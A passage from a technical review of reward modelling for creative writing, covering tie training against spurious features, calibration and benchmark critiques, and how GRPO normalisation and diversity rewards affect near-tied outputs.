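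The researchers tested the rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. For the second, they took pairs of safe and unsafe answers from a public dataset and always treated the safe answer as the winner. They inserted blue diamond emojis into both answers, usually more of them into the safe one. Each tie consisted of a safe answer as shown in training and the same answer with its emojis removed. The table shows Llama's accuracy with the correlations reversed, after adding 500 ties from a pool of 2,000 to 5,000 ordinary pairs:

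| Task | 500 ties at random | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. The hotel figures are not comparable with those from the earlier study because this version was harder. When trained without ties, the model was right only 30.5% of the time in the reversed test.

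Accuracy in a reversed test can also rise because the model has learned to dislike emojis rather than to ignore them, so the researchers ran another test in which emojis had no relation to safety. Accuracy was still higher with selected ties than with random ones, at 81.3% against 77.5%. A slower selection method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance, matched the simple rule on hotels but did worse on emojis. Selection also did better than random ties on both tasks in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B.

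Training with all 2,000 ties lowered the emoji task's accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%, because emojis did predict the winner in those pairs. The hotel task showed no such drop.

When there were many ties, further training of the model already trained on ordinary pairs gave worse results than training a new one. With the full pool, its accuracy in the reversed hotel test was 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a new model. Adding the ties had improved its accuracy but also increased the average squared gap between tied hotels. Developers who add many ties would therefore probably get better results by retraining from the beginning.

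Every tie in these experiments was real, because the researchers created it by changing only irrelevant details. Ties that people report between stories would include mistakes. If a tired reader marks a good story and a dull one as tied, a competent reward model will give them very different scores, and that pair will be among the first that the selection rule picks. Developers who use the rule on human ties would need someone to reread the selected pairs.

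### Ties between acceptable outputs

Reward models for video face a similar problem. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, asked annotators whether each video passed or failed on faults such as deformed bodies and impossible motion. Pairing a passing video with a failing one gives a win for the passing video. If the reward model is trained only on wins, nothing limits how far apart the scores of two passing videos can be, so it may give a few of them very high scores because of some accidental feature. A video generator trained on those scores will learn to produce that feature.

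Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of passing videos, with a target of 0.5, to the ordinary wins. They left out pairs of failing videos, since one failure can be much worse than another. For comparison, they also trained a model with a tie-outcome loss and 150,000 additional ties between failing videos. They then used each reward model to train the same video generator:

| Training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity of generated videos | Motion quality |
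|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Wins and ties between passing videos | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Wins and both kinds of tie, with a tie-outcome loss | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Training on ties between passing videos hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, but the generator trained with it scored clearly higher on both measures. A test that only counts how often the reward model picks the correct winner could miss this benefit, because it doesn't measure the gap between the scores of two good outputs. The last row changes both the data and the loss, so the ties between failing videos may not have caused the harm. The results are also reported without margins of error.

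Lian and colleagues suggest checking, before applying this method to a new quality, whether two items that both pass are equal or nearly equal in that quality. Two stories that each keep a character's name the same throughout are equal in that respect. But two stories that both pass as "a good story" may be far apart in quality, and labelling them as ties would teach the reward model to ignore the difference between competent and excellent writing.

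Another method, RRM (robust reward model training), creates ties without anyone having to judge quality. For each prompt, it takes two answers to other prompts and labels them equally good. Since both are off-topic, neither should score higher for its length or ornament. This method has an advantage over changing emojis or lobby sizes because developers don't have to know which features are spurious.

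However, *Selective Tie Learning* notes that the theory of tie training does not cover such pairs, because the two responses usually differ in substance as well as style. This could matter for fiction. If the prompt asks for a limerick about cheese, a well-written story about a ferry and a clumsy one are equally useless answers. A tie between them teaches the model that relevance comes first, but it may also reduce the weight the model gives to good prose. The size of that reduction depends on whether the model learns to ignore prose quality only in off-topic answers.

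### Equal probabilities for equally good texts

In DPO, a model that learns a tie perfectly still keeps the starting model's odds between the two texts. An untested idea is to reward the model for giving two outputs equal probability when people have no preference between them.

Training could begin with tasks where the right behaviour is random, such as putting a list of words in arbitrary order or picking a whole number from 0 to 99. The reward would depend on how evenly the answers were spread over many attempts. An accidental preference that affected these answers would make them uneven, so training would work against it. The same principle could apply to any two answers that people rate as equal. In the earlier example of the woman at the ferry, the probabilities of naming her "Ruth" and "Ines" would each move to 50%.

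The idea is harder to apply to whole texts. If one opening has 20 more tokens than another and each extra token has a probability of one half, the longer opening starts out about a million times less likely. Making the two equally likely would distort the model badly. Developers could instead equalise the probabilities of groups of texts, but the result would depend on how they defined the groups. Ornate and plain openings would each get half the probability, or a third if comic openings were counted separately. It's also unknown whether a model that learns to pick numbers evenly would write less predictable fiction.

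### Random labels or slight preferences

Instead of assigning a random winner to a tied pair, readers could look harder and decide which text is slightly better. If they judged correctly, and the ornate text was better about half the time, their labels would reduce the model's weight on ornament, as random labels do, and also teach it a little about quality.

But this extra lesson shrinks as the texts approach equality, and it takes more work than recording a tie. Spurious features, such as ornament or the familiarity behind typicality bias, can also sway close decisions most easily. If readers chose the ornate text in 56% of 1,000 such pairs, their labels would teach the model a gap of 0.24 in favour of the ornate text, while random labels would teach it a gap close to zero.

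This argument depends on the 56% being a mistake. If readers do enjoy ornate openings slightly more, random labels erase a true preference that a soft label would keep. That loss may still be worth accepting. At β = 0.1, keeping the gap of 0.24 leads to 92% ornate openings, while a gap of zero leaves a balanced starting model at 50%, which is much closer to the readers' 56%.

Developers could also look for pairs in which the plainer text is clearly better. Each of these pairs reduces the model's preference for ornament more than a tie does, because no label favors the ornate text. But this method only works for features that someone has thought of and can measure, and too many such pairs would make the model penalize ornament. Training on ties moves the weight on ornament toward zero but not below it. It can also reduce the weight on features that nobody has listed, as long as the tied texts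 happen to differ in them.

### When style is part of the quality

None of these experiments used fiction, so the case for training on tied stories rests on how the loss works. In the hotel task, a formula determined which details were irrelevant, but for stories a person has to judge whether two texts are equally good and can go only by how good they seem. If hurried readers supply both the ordinary labels and the ties, the tied texts will be ones that make equally good first impressions, and training on them won't reduce the model's reliance on first impressions.

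Ties are more useful when careful readers judge them. Suppose two editors read a pair of stories twice and find them equally good, although most hurried readers prefer the first. Training on this pair as a tie reduces the weight on whatever attracted the hurried readers, but it can't correct a mistake that the editors share with those readers. The judgement of equality doesn't have to be perfect. In simulations for *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ties between items of slightly different quality still worked, provided the items differed much more in their spurious features.

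A more basic difficulty is that the theory assumes a clean division between features that matter and features that don't. If a feature is spurious, changing it alone should not change readers' preferences. But ornament is spurious for some requests and part of the quality for others. Removing "violet ink" and "slow iron promise" from the ornate ferry opening would keep the events but lose most of the atmosphere, which might improve a story for six-year-olds but would probably hurt a gothic novel.

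Tie training works better for small, accidental habits. Two copies of a story that differ only in whether a woman is called Ruth or Ines are almost certainly equal in quality, and so are many pairs that differ only in whether the first sentence mentions the weather. Developers could easily make such pairs by asking a language model for the change and having readers confirm that the story is no better or worse. Rhythm, register and imagery need much more caution, because changing them may affect how good the text is even if the content stays the same.

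Some ties are between texts whose different merits balance, such as an opening with atmosphere and one with a strong character. Training on these ties teaches the model how readers trade one merit against the other, which is useful but does not make it indifferent to style. Suppose the model gives atmosphere a weight of 0.6 and character a weight of 0.2, and the first opening has one more unit of atmosphere while the second has one more unit of character. Their scores then differ by 0.4. Training on the tie lowers the atmosphere weight and raises the character weight by the same amount until both are 0.4, so the model still rewards both merits.

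Training on ties is less suited to contested pairs. If 13 readers firmly prefer the ornate opening and 12 firmly prefer the plain one, labelling the pair both ways gives a reward gap of zero, close to the 0.08 that matches their votes. This is accurate as an average, but it teaches the reward model to ignore ornament, which mattered to all 25 readers, so the model can no longer help to serve either group.

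The methods for choosing informative ties make this more likely because they favour pairs with a large gap between scores or a strong contrast in style, and a strong contrast in style also divides readers with opposite tastes. Developers can reduce the risk by building ties only from individual readers who said "no preference", ideally twice with the order of the pair swapped, rather than from evenly split votes.

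## Testing a reward model on subjective writing

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the text that people chose. This figure may not reflect improvements in a generator's output, as happened when Lian and colleagues trained on ties between passing videos.

### The accuracy ceiling on near-ties

A reward model that perfectly predicted the share of readers who prefer each opening would give the ornate ferry opening a 56% chance of winning and rank it first. A randomly chosen reader would agree with that ranking only 56% of the time, and no reward model can do better on this pair without information about the individual reader.

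For a whole test set, the highest possible accuracy is the average of

max(q, 1 − q)

where q is the share of readers who prefer the first text. If half the pairs split 95–5 and the other half split 56–44, the ceiling is 75.5%. A reward model that scores 75% on this test is almost perfect, but the same score would be poor if every pair split 95–5. Using a panel's majority as the label raises the ceiling slowly, to only 73% for the ferry openings with 25 readers.

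Accuracy also does not depend on the size of the reward gap. The next table adds the log loss, which is the training loss averaged over all 25 votes. Lower values are better.

| Gap (ornate minus plain) | Predicted share for ornate | Agreement with a random reader | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | 44% | 44% | 0.715 |
| 0.24 | 56% | 56% | 0.686 |
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 0.753 |
| 3 | 95% | 56% | 1.369 |
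| 5 | 99% | 56% | 2.207 |

Accuracy is the same for any positive gap, although a gap of 5 would affect a writing model far more than a gap of 0.24. A reward model that narrowly favours the plain opening disagrees with the majority, so it has lower accuracy than one that favours the ornate opening by 1, but its log loss is better (lower).

### Calibration and the spread of scores

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the shares of readers who prefer each text. To check this, developers can group pairs by predicted probability. Where the model gives one text a 70–80% chance of being preferred, readers should choose that text about 75% of the time. One reader per pair is enough if the group is large, since 400 votes give a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

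Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average. If a model predicts 56% for every pair, but half of the pairs split 95–5 and the other half 17–83, the average is still 56%. Finding such errors takes several readers per pair. Even with 25 readers, the observed share has a standard error of about 10 points on a near-tie, so a perfect predictor would appear to miss by about 8 points on average.

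Calibration alone is also not enough. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is calibrated if the texts are in random order, but it is useless for choosing between them. This problem shows up in the model's log loss, which is always 0.693.

If every score gap is three times too large, dividing all scores by three corrects them, and tripling β has the same effect on the optimised writing model. Rescaling cannot fix a model that gives near-ties almost the same gaps as clear wins, as the standard reward model in *Diverging Preferences* did for pairs that strongly divided annotators.

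Another test measures the spread of scores among texts that readers consider equally good. If those scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random texts differ by 1.13 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size corresponds to a 76% preference for the higher-scoring text, although readers have no preference. The spread is most informative when compared with the gap between good and bad texts, because a reward model can give large scores overall and still score the good texts close together.

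RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, applies this idea in its ties subset, where each question has several correct answers. One such question asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Developers could test names for the woman at the ferry in the same way. For whole stories, readers would have to judge which ones are equally good.

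### Infinity-Chat's 25 readers per item

Jiang and colleagues collected the kind of data these tests need. For each of 50 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, they sorted model outputs into 15 clusters and took one response from each to get a varied set. Twenty-five crowd workers rated every response from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 ratings. The researchers also made ten pairs per prompt and had 25 people compare each pair, which produced 12,500 more labels. The comparison scale had "much better" at each end, for one response or the other, and "similar / hard to tell" in the middle.

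The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and two judge models, GPT-4o and Prometheus, with each judge using two rubrics. They also measured how predictable each response was to 56 language models. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.33 for reward models, 0.31 for judges and 0.36 for predictability.

Predictability did even better on the pairs, where its correlation with readers' preferences ranged from 0.31 to 0.46 across the language models, while five of the six reward models were below 0.25. This fits typicality bias, although the more predictable responses may also have been better.

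Jiang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on responses of similar quality and found weaker correlations. They conclude that the models track people less well on such responses. However, narrowing the range of quality lowers a correlation even when a model's ability stays the same. If the full correlation is r and the subset has k times the original standard deviation of quality, the expected correlation is

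rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Keeping the middle 40% of a normal distribution leaves k at about 0.30. With r = 0.33, the expected correlation is then 0.10. The next table compares this calculation with the reward models' results when the researchers chose the most tightly clustered ratings across all prompts:

| Responses kept | Expected from the narrower range | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
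| 60% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The calculation is approximate because it assumes normally distributed ratings and the study used rank correlations. Still, the narrower range could account for nearly all of the fall. Jiang and colleagues checked several ways of choosing similar responses but compared the correlations without correcting for range.

One of those checks supports this explanation. When they chose the most similar 40% of responses separately within each prompt, the reward models' correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. That selection keeps the differences between prompts, so the overall range of quality shrinks much less. But this result doesn't show that reward models handle similar responses well, because the correlation could come from those differences. Preference training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a fairer test would calculate the correlation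 within each prompt.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the pairwise comparisons don't mix prompts. Averaged over the six reward models, the correlation was 0.20 on all 500 pairs and 0.09 on the 300 pairs most often called similar by readers. The range is again narrower in this subset, because its pairs were chosen for small differences in human preference.

The results for contested responses depend on how the researchers measured disagreement. When they ranked responses by entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the scale, the reward models' correlation fell to 0.29 on the 120 most disputed responses and −0.07 on the top 30. When they ranked by the share of raters who did not give the most common rating, the correlations for the same two group sizes were 0.36 and 0.38, slightly above the figure for the full set. A correlation from 30 responses has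 a margin of error of about 0.36. Selecting responses by entropy also narrows the range of quality, since ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3.

For pairs, the measure of disagreement was

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

If 13 readers prefer one response and 12 the other, the disagreement measure is 0.48. If all 25 call the responses similar, it is 0.50, the highest possible value. The measure treats unanimous indifference as the strongest disagreement, so the "disagreed" pairs can include those where readers had no preference as well as those where their preferences conflicted.

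Jiang and colleagues describe weak correlations as poor calibration, but correlation cannot measure calibration. Multiplying every reward gap by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but makes the predicted probabilities far more extreme. Researchers could use the paper's dataset to test calibration directly by converting each model's reward gaps into probabilities and comparing them with the votes of 25 readers on each of the 500 pairs.

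### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests reward models on creative quality. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. The researchers filtered out responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight broad genres.

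Standard reward models, which output a score directly, averaged 52.7%. The abstract contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. But 81.8% is the result of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs alone:

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
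| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

These six figures average 64.6%, which leaves a difference of about 12 points between the two kinds of reward model, compared with 29 in the abstract. Reasoning may help, but the lowest-scoring model in the table also reasons first and scores barely above chance in Chinese. The 14 general language models tested as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with explicit reasoning did no better overall than the others.

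The 52.7% average also needs care because it covers only four models, one of which, AceMath-7B, was built for mathematics. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the English pairs, almost nine standard errors above chance, so at least one standard reward model has some ability at the task. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match so closely, so one row may be a copying error. Leaving out one of the two rows would raise the average only to 53.5%.

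Ying and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, AceMath-7B scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8%. Almost every score in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that it contains only 11 pairs. If so, the two models judged two and nine pairs correctly. Random guessing on 11 pairs would give an accuracy with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. English poetry and scriptwriting appear to have about 25 and 23 pairs, so some of the large differences in those genres may also be due to chance.

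The benchmark also doesn't control for length as well as its description suggests. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for preferred responses and 593 for rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair were close in length, these figures would be similar. A reward model's bias toward long or short responses could therefore affect its score.

These scores don't show how a reward model treats near-ties, because a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by at least one point on the four-point scale. In the typical English pair, one response scored 3 and the other scored 2. Some contested pairs could still qualify. If the score gap is an average, two annotators could rate one response two points higher while the third rated the other response one point higher, and the label would not show the disagreement.

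Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on 526 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. Qwen3-32B scored 61.6%, or 63.9% when it reasoned before answering. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. A written rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but did not improve these other judges' scores. Stronger models have appeared since. The judges tested were general models, so their results do not update the figures for trained reward models.

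### Reddit stories in LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' upvotes instead of annotators' scores. It pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. It uses 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. To reduce the advantage of being posted early, the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. Longer stories had won 65% of the time, so the researchers also removed pairs until long and short stories won equally often.

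The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story in 73% of test pairs. Reward models trained on LitBench reached 78%, whether they output a score or named the winner. Training a model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although the results on WritingPreferenceBench suggest that this would raise it.

Fein and colleagues removed pairs in which the upvote counts differed by less than 25%. This excludes many near-ties, but some of the remaining labels may still be arbitrary. For example, a pair with 14 and 10 upvotes passes the filter. If 24 readers each chose at random between two equally good stories, the split would be at least that uneven about 54% of the time. Readers who upvote a story are not choosing between two stories, but the comparison shows how weak the evidence can be when few people vote.

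The researchers also ran a test much closer to how developers use a reward model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a reward model trained on LitBench ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, almost the same split as for the ferry openings.

This result supports the reward model, since readers preferred its choices more often than not. But if the model could identify clear differences in quality among the 64 stories, comparing its highest- and lowest-ranked stories should have produced a much larger majority. Perhaps the stories were too similar in quality, or the model relied on features that mattered to Reddit users but not to these readers. The 56.4% is also an average over prompts, so readers may have clearly preferred the model's choice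 for some prompts and the other story for others. On five other writing benchmarks, the LitBench-trained model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, so its skill did not transfer reliably to other kinds of text.

### Choosing one story from four

*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 sets of four stories. In each set, a reward model must give the highest score to the one chosen story. The best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge, scored 66.3%. StoryReward-Qwen, a reward model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs, scored 75.0%.

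Because chance is 25%, these scores look lower than they would on pairs. If the chosen story has the same gap Δ over each rejected story, the Bradley-Terry assumptions give it a probability of

e^Δ / (e^Δ + 3)

of coming first. Solving for Δ gives an equivalent accuracy on pairs:

| Model | One story from four | Equivalent on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 50% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 14.9% | 34% |
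| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 32.7% | 59% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 49.7% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 86% |
| StoryReward-Qwen | 75.0% | 90% |

By this measure, GPT-4o did much better on StoryRMB than general judges usually did on the other two benchmarks. The labeling method may be part of the reason. Four language models first scored the stories. When their rankings strongly disagreed, people ranked the stories from scratch. Otherwise, people checked the models' majority choice. GPT-4o was not one of the four, but language models may score stories similarly, and a person checking a proposed winner may accept it when the stories are close.

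QRM scored well below chance, so it must have systematically favoured stories that the benchmark counts as worse. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did worse when the chosen story was by a human and the alternatives were by language models, which they attribute to a preference for machine-written text. Training a writing model on such a preference would reinforce the style it already has.

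Unlike WritingPreferenceBench, StoryRMB does not require a minimum gap between the best story and the runner-up, so near-ties can remain in the data. Each still has a single correct answer. If readers split 14 to 11 between the two best stories, a reward model that scores them almost equally gets no credit when it ranks the runner-up higher.

Xia and colleagues also tested how well reward models choose among 16 stories from the same language model. Two annotators ranked the stories for each of about 100 prompts, with a senior annotator settling disagreements. Against each of five existing reward models, StoryReward-Qwen chose the higher-ranked story in 68% to 75% of cases and the lower-ranked one in 14% to 26%. The rankings show which reward model makes better selections, but not whether the annotators found the selected stories clearly better or almost equal.

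### Changing one feature at a time

Developers can find out what a reward model responds to by changing one feature of a text and seeing how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any quirks of the rewriting process would affect both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

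On average, four reward models and three language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs. A model's strong preference for a feature is a fault only if readers do not share it. Overall, the models preferred lists in 89.5% of cases, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

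The results for jargon suggest that a reward model can turn a slight preference in its labels into a strong one. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On its own, that share corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18, but in the controlled pairs the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did. Jargon may have been correlated with other qualities in the training data, so the 54.4% share does not prove that the labels caused the whole effect.

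The rate of disagreement with the majority has the same ceiling problem as accuracy. People chose the excessively agreeable answer about half the time. If all those pairs were exact ties, any model would disagree with the majority of three people on about half of them, so a disagreement rate of around 40% doesn't necessarily mean the model is biased. The measure also records only which text scores higher, not by how much, so a reward model that adds 0.01 to the score for every list can look the same as one that adds 3.

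Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched readers' preference for lists and the new pairs trained them to score lists lower. Training on ties would be less likely to overcorrect in this way.

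These tests used questions and answers, but the method should also work for fiction. Developers could take 100 plain story openings, have a language model write an ornate version of each, and then have it rewrite the ornate version back into plain prose. Readers would compare the ornate version with the final plain one, with "no preference" as an option. If 56% of readers who stated a preference chose the ornate version, and the reward model scored it 1 point higher on average, the model would be giving ornament about four times the weight that readers do.

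An average can hide differences between genres. If a reward model scores ornate prose one point above plain prose in gothic novels and one point below it in stories for six-year-olds, the average gap is zero, even though the model may be responding sensibly to each request. Developers should therefore report the gap for each genre. They should also score pairs that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether a character is named Ruth or Ines. The gaps on those pairs show how much scores change for no good reason, and a preference for ornate prose that is smaller than those gaps may not mean anything.

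## Optimising a writing model against small reward differences

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still lead to a uniform style. Suppose it scores the ornate ferry opening 0.24 above the plain one, as the readers' votes imply. Optimisation at β = 0.1 then produces 92% ornate openings, as shown earlier. Many training methods also rescale rewards before using them, which can make the gap between near-tied responses much larger.

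### How rescaling enlarges a near-tie

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The writing model produces a group of outputs for each prompt, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows two invented groups of four openings, whose scores span 0.01 in one group and 1 in the other.

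| Opening | Reward, near-tied group | Reward, varied group | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.000 | 5.0 | −1.31 |
| B | 5.003 | 5.3 | −0.53 |
| C | 5.007 | 5.7 | +0.53 |
| D | 5.010 | 6.0 | +1.31 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of readers would prefer D to A in the varied group, but only 50.2% would in the near-tied group. After the division, both groups push the writing model towards D equally strongly.

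The same happens to a difference in style. If a group has two ornate and two plain openings, and openings of the same kind get the same score, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the gap between the two scores. The ferry gap of 0.24 becomes 2, and so would a gap of 0.002. In practice, openings also differ in other ways. If those differences gave the scores a standard deviation of 1, the style gap would stay close to 0.24. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore does the most harm on prompts where all the outputs are about equally good.

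Optimising a writing model against small reward differences amplifies errors in the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. If the errors stay the same size while the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth of its original value, this minimum rises a hundredfold.

*AlphaBet* (2026) tested dividing by the standard deviation on a model that forecasts events. The model's probabilities became too extreme and steadily less accurate, although its top choice was right about as often. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendations, in which 40 people name items they would want. An item that one person named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. This is a worst case, and the division improved results in some of the paper's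 experiments.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters less with right-or-wrong rewards, because the standard deviation varies only by a factor of 1.51 across groups of eight with mixed results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that leaving out the division made little difference on school maths problems.

The best-known variant without this step is Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which also stops dividing each output's loss by its length. In the example above, the near-tied group's advantages would then be a hundredth as large as the varied group's. Another option is to divide all advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts, which preserves their relative sizes across groups. With either change, a small β still amplifies reward differences.

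### A stronger KL penalty and a minimum difference

A larger β reduces the effect of every reward gap. At β = 0.6, the ferry gap raises the share of ornate openings from 50% to about 60%. Typicality bias also has less effect, because the exponent γ = 1 + α/β moves closer to 1.

The drawback of a strong penalty is that good but rare texts stay rare. Suppose an excellent opening scores 3 points above an ordinary one, but the starting model writes only one excellent opening for every 1,000 ordinary ones. The fully trained model would write the excellent kind almost every time at β = 0.1, but only about 13% of the time at β = 0.6. A strong penalty also preserves any narrowness in the starting model.

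Developers could instead ignore differences that are too small for the reward model to judge reliably. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, provide the kind of data needed to set a threshold. They trained a reward model that scores prose from 1 to 10, then had nine professional writers rank texts it had scored. A writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when two scores differed by 0.5 or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3.

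With this reward model, a developer might give every output in a group the same reward if their scores were all within 0.5 of each other. The group would then have no effect on training except through the KL penalty. The 55% may partly reflect a real preference, but optimisation would greatly exaggerate it.

Rounding the scores is a poor substitute for a threshold. Scores of 5.49 and 5.51 round to 5 and 6, and dividing by the standard deviation would then give that small difference full weight. A threshold can't correct large errors, such as a reward model that adds 3 points for every list. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not use their scores for reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on them would still need testing.

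### Rewarding variety

When several texts are about equally good, a reward for variety can favour those that differ from the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The method uses a classifier to identify which outputs in a group have essentially the same content. Each output's diversity is the share of the other outputs that differ from it, and DARLING multiplies the quality reward by this share. In a group of four jokes where only two use the same pun, those two have a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1.

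When outputs are nearly tied on quality, variety determines which gets the higher reward. If a joke with the shared pun scores 5.01 and a different joke scores 5.00, their final rewards are 3.34 and 5.00. However, the product depends on the quality scale's zero point, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. If both scores were 10 points lower, the repeated pun would get −3.33 and the different joke −5.00, so the method would favour repetition. Developers therefore need to put quality scores on a positive scale before multiplying.

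The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 general chat prompts and counted the meaningfully different answers the models gave on a test of variety. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the count from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also scored higher than GRPO on quality, including on a creative-writing test, but language models judged the quality. DARLING also leaves out the division by standard deviation, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the diversity reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses a similar product of rewards as a baseline, with an optional extra factor for differing from a reference set.

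In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) define variety in terms more specific to fiction. They reward a group of stories for spreading evenly over genres, styles and tones, and for using different names. In the simplest version of the name reward, if three of four ferry stories name only Ruth and the fourth names only Ines, each Ruth story gets a reward of 1/3 and the Ines story gets 1.

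A story earns the diversity reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold. That score comes mainly from three yes-or-no checks of whether the story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no comments about itself. A slight preference for ornate prose therefore can't affect the reward, but a real difference between competent and excellent prose can't either. Diversity scores were on average more than 9% higher than with other methods.

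A model can exploit any measure of variety it is trained to increase. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos warn that this can happen with measures based on wording or embeddings, and use those only for evaluation. They use a language model to label genre, style and tone, but a writing model could also learn superficial cues that change those labels.

### Pairwise rewards with ties removed

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (May 2026), Cao, Peng and colleagues trained small models to answer in the voice of a given character, combining pairwise comparisons with a diversity reward. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, which the method splits randomly into pairs. A language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. If it picks the same response both times, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative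 one. Longer winners get a smaller reward. If the judge changes its answer, the pair counts as a tie, and both responses drop out of that training step.

The diversity term measures how far a response's embedding lies from the average of its subgroup, rescaled so that the most unusual response gets 1 and the least unusual gets 0. Rescaling could exaggerate tiny differences, as dividing by the standard deviation does, so the method sets the term to zero when the distances are too similar. It then adds the two rewards and divides the sum by the standard deviation of the remaining responses.

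Swapping the order of the responses removes some near-ties but not all. A judge that chose at random would pick the same response twice half the time, so half of its ties would stay in training. A judge with a slight but consistent preference for ornate prose would pick the ornate response both times, and that response would get the full reward. Removing tied responses also removes their diversity reward, even though variety reduces quality least when responses are nearly tied.

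The table shows how many groups of similar meaning the responses formed:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

The pairwise method kept about 30% more clusters than GRPO on average, but far fewer than the untrained models. Without the diversity term, the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 1.84 clusters, slightly below GRPO, so comparing in both orders and removing ties did not preserve variety on their own.

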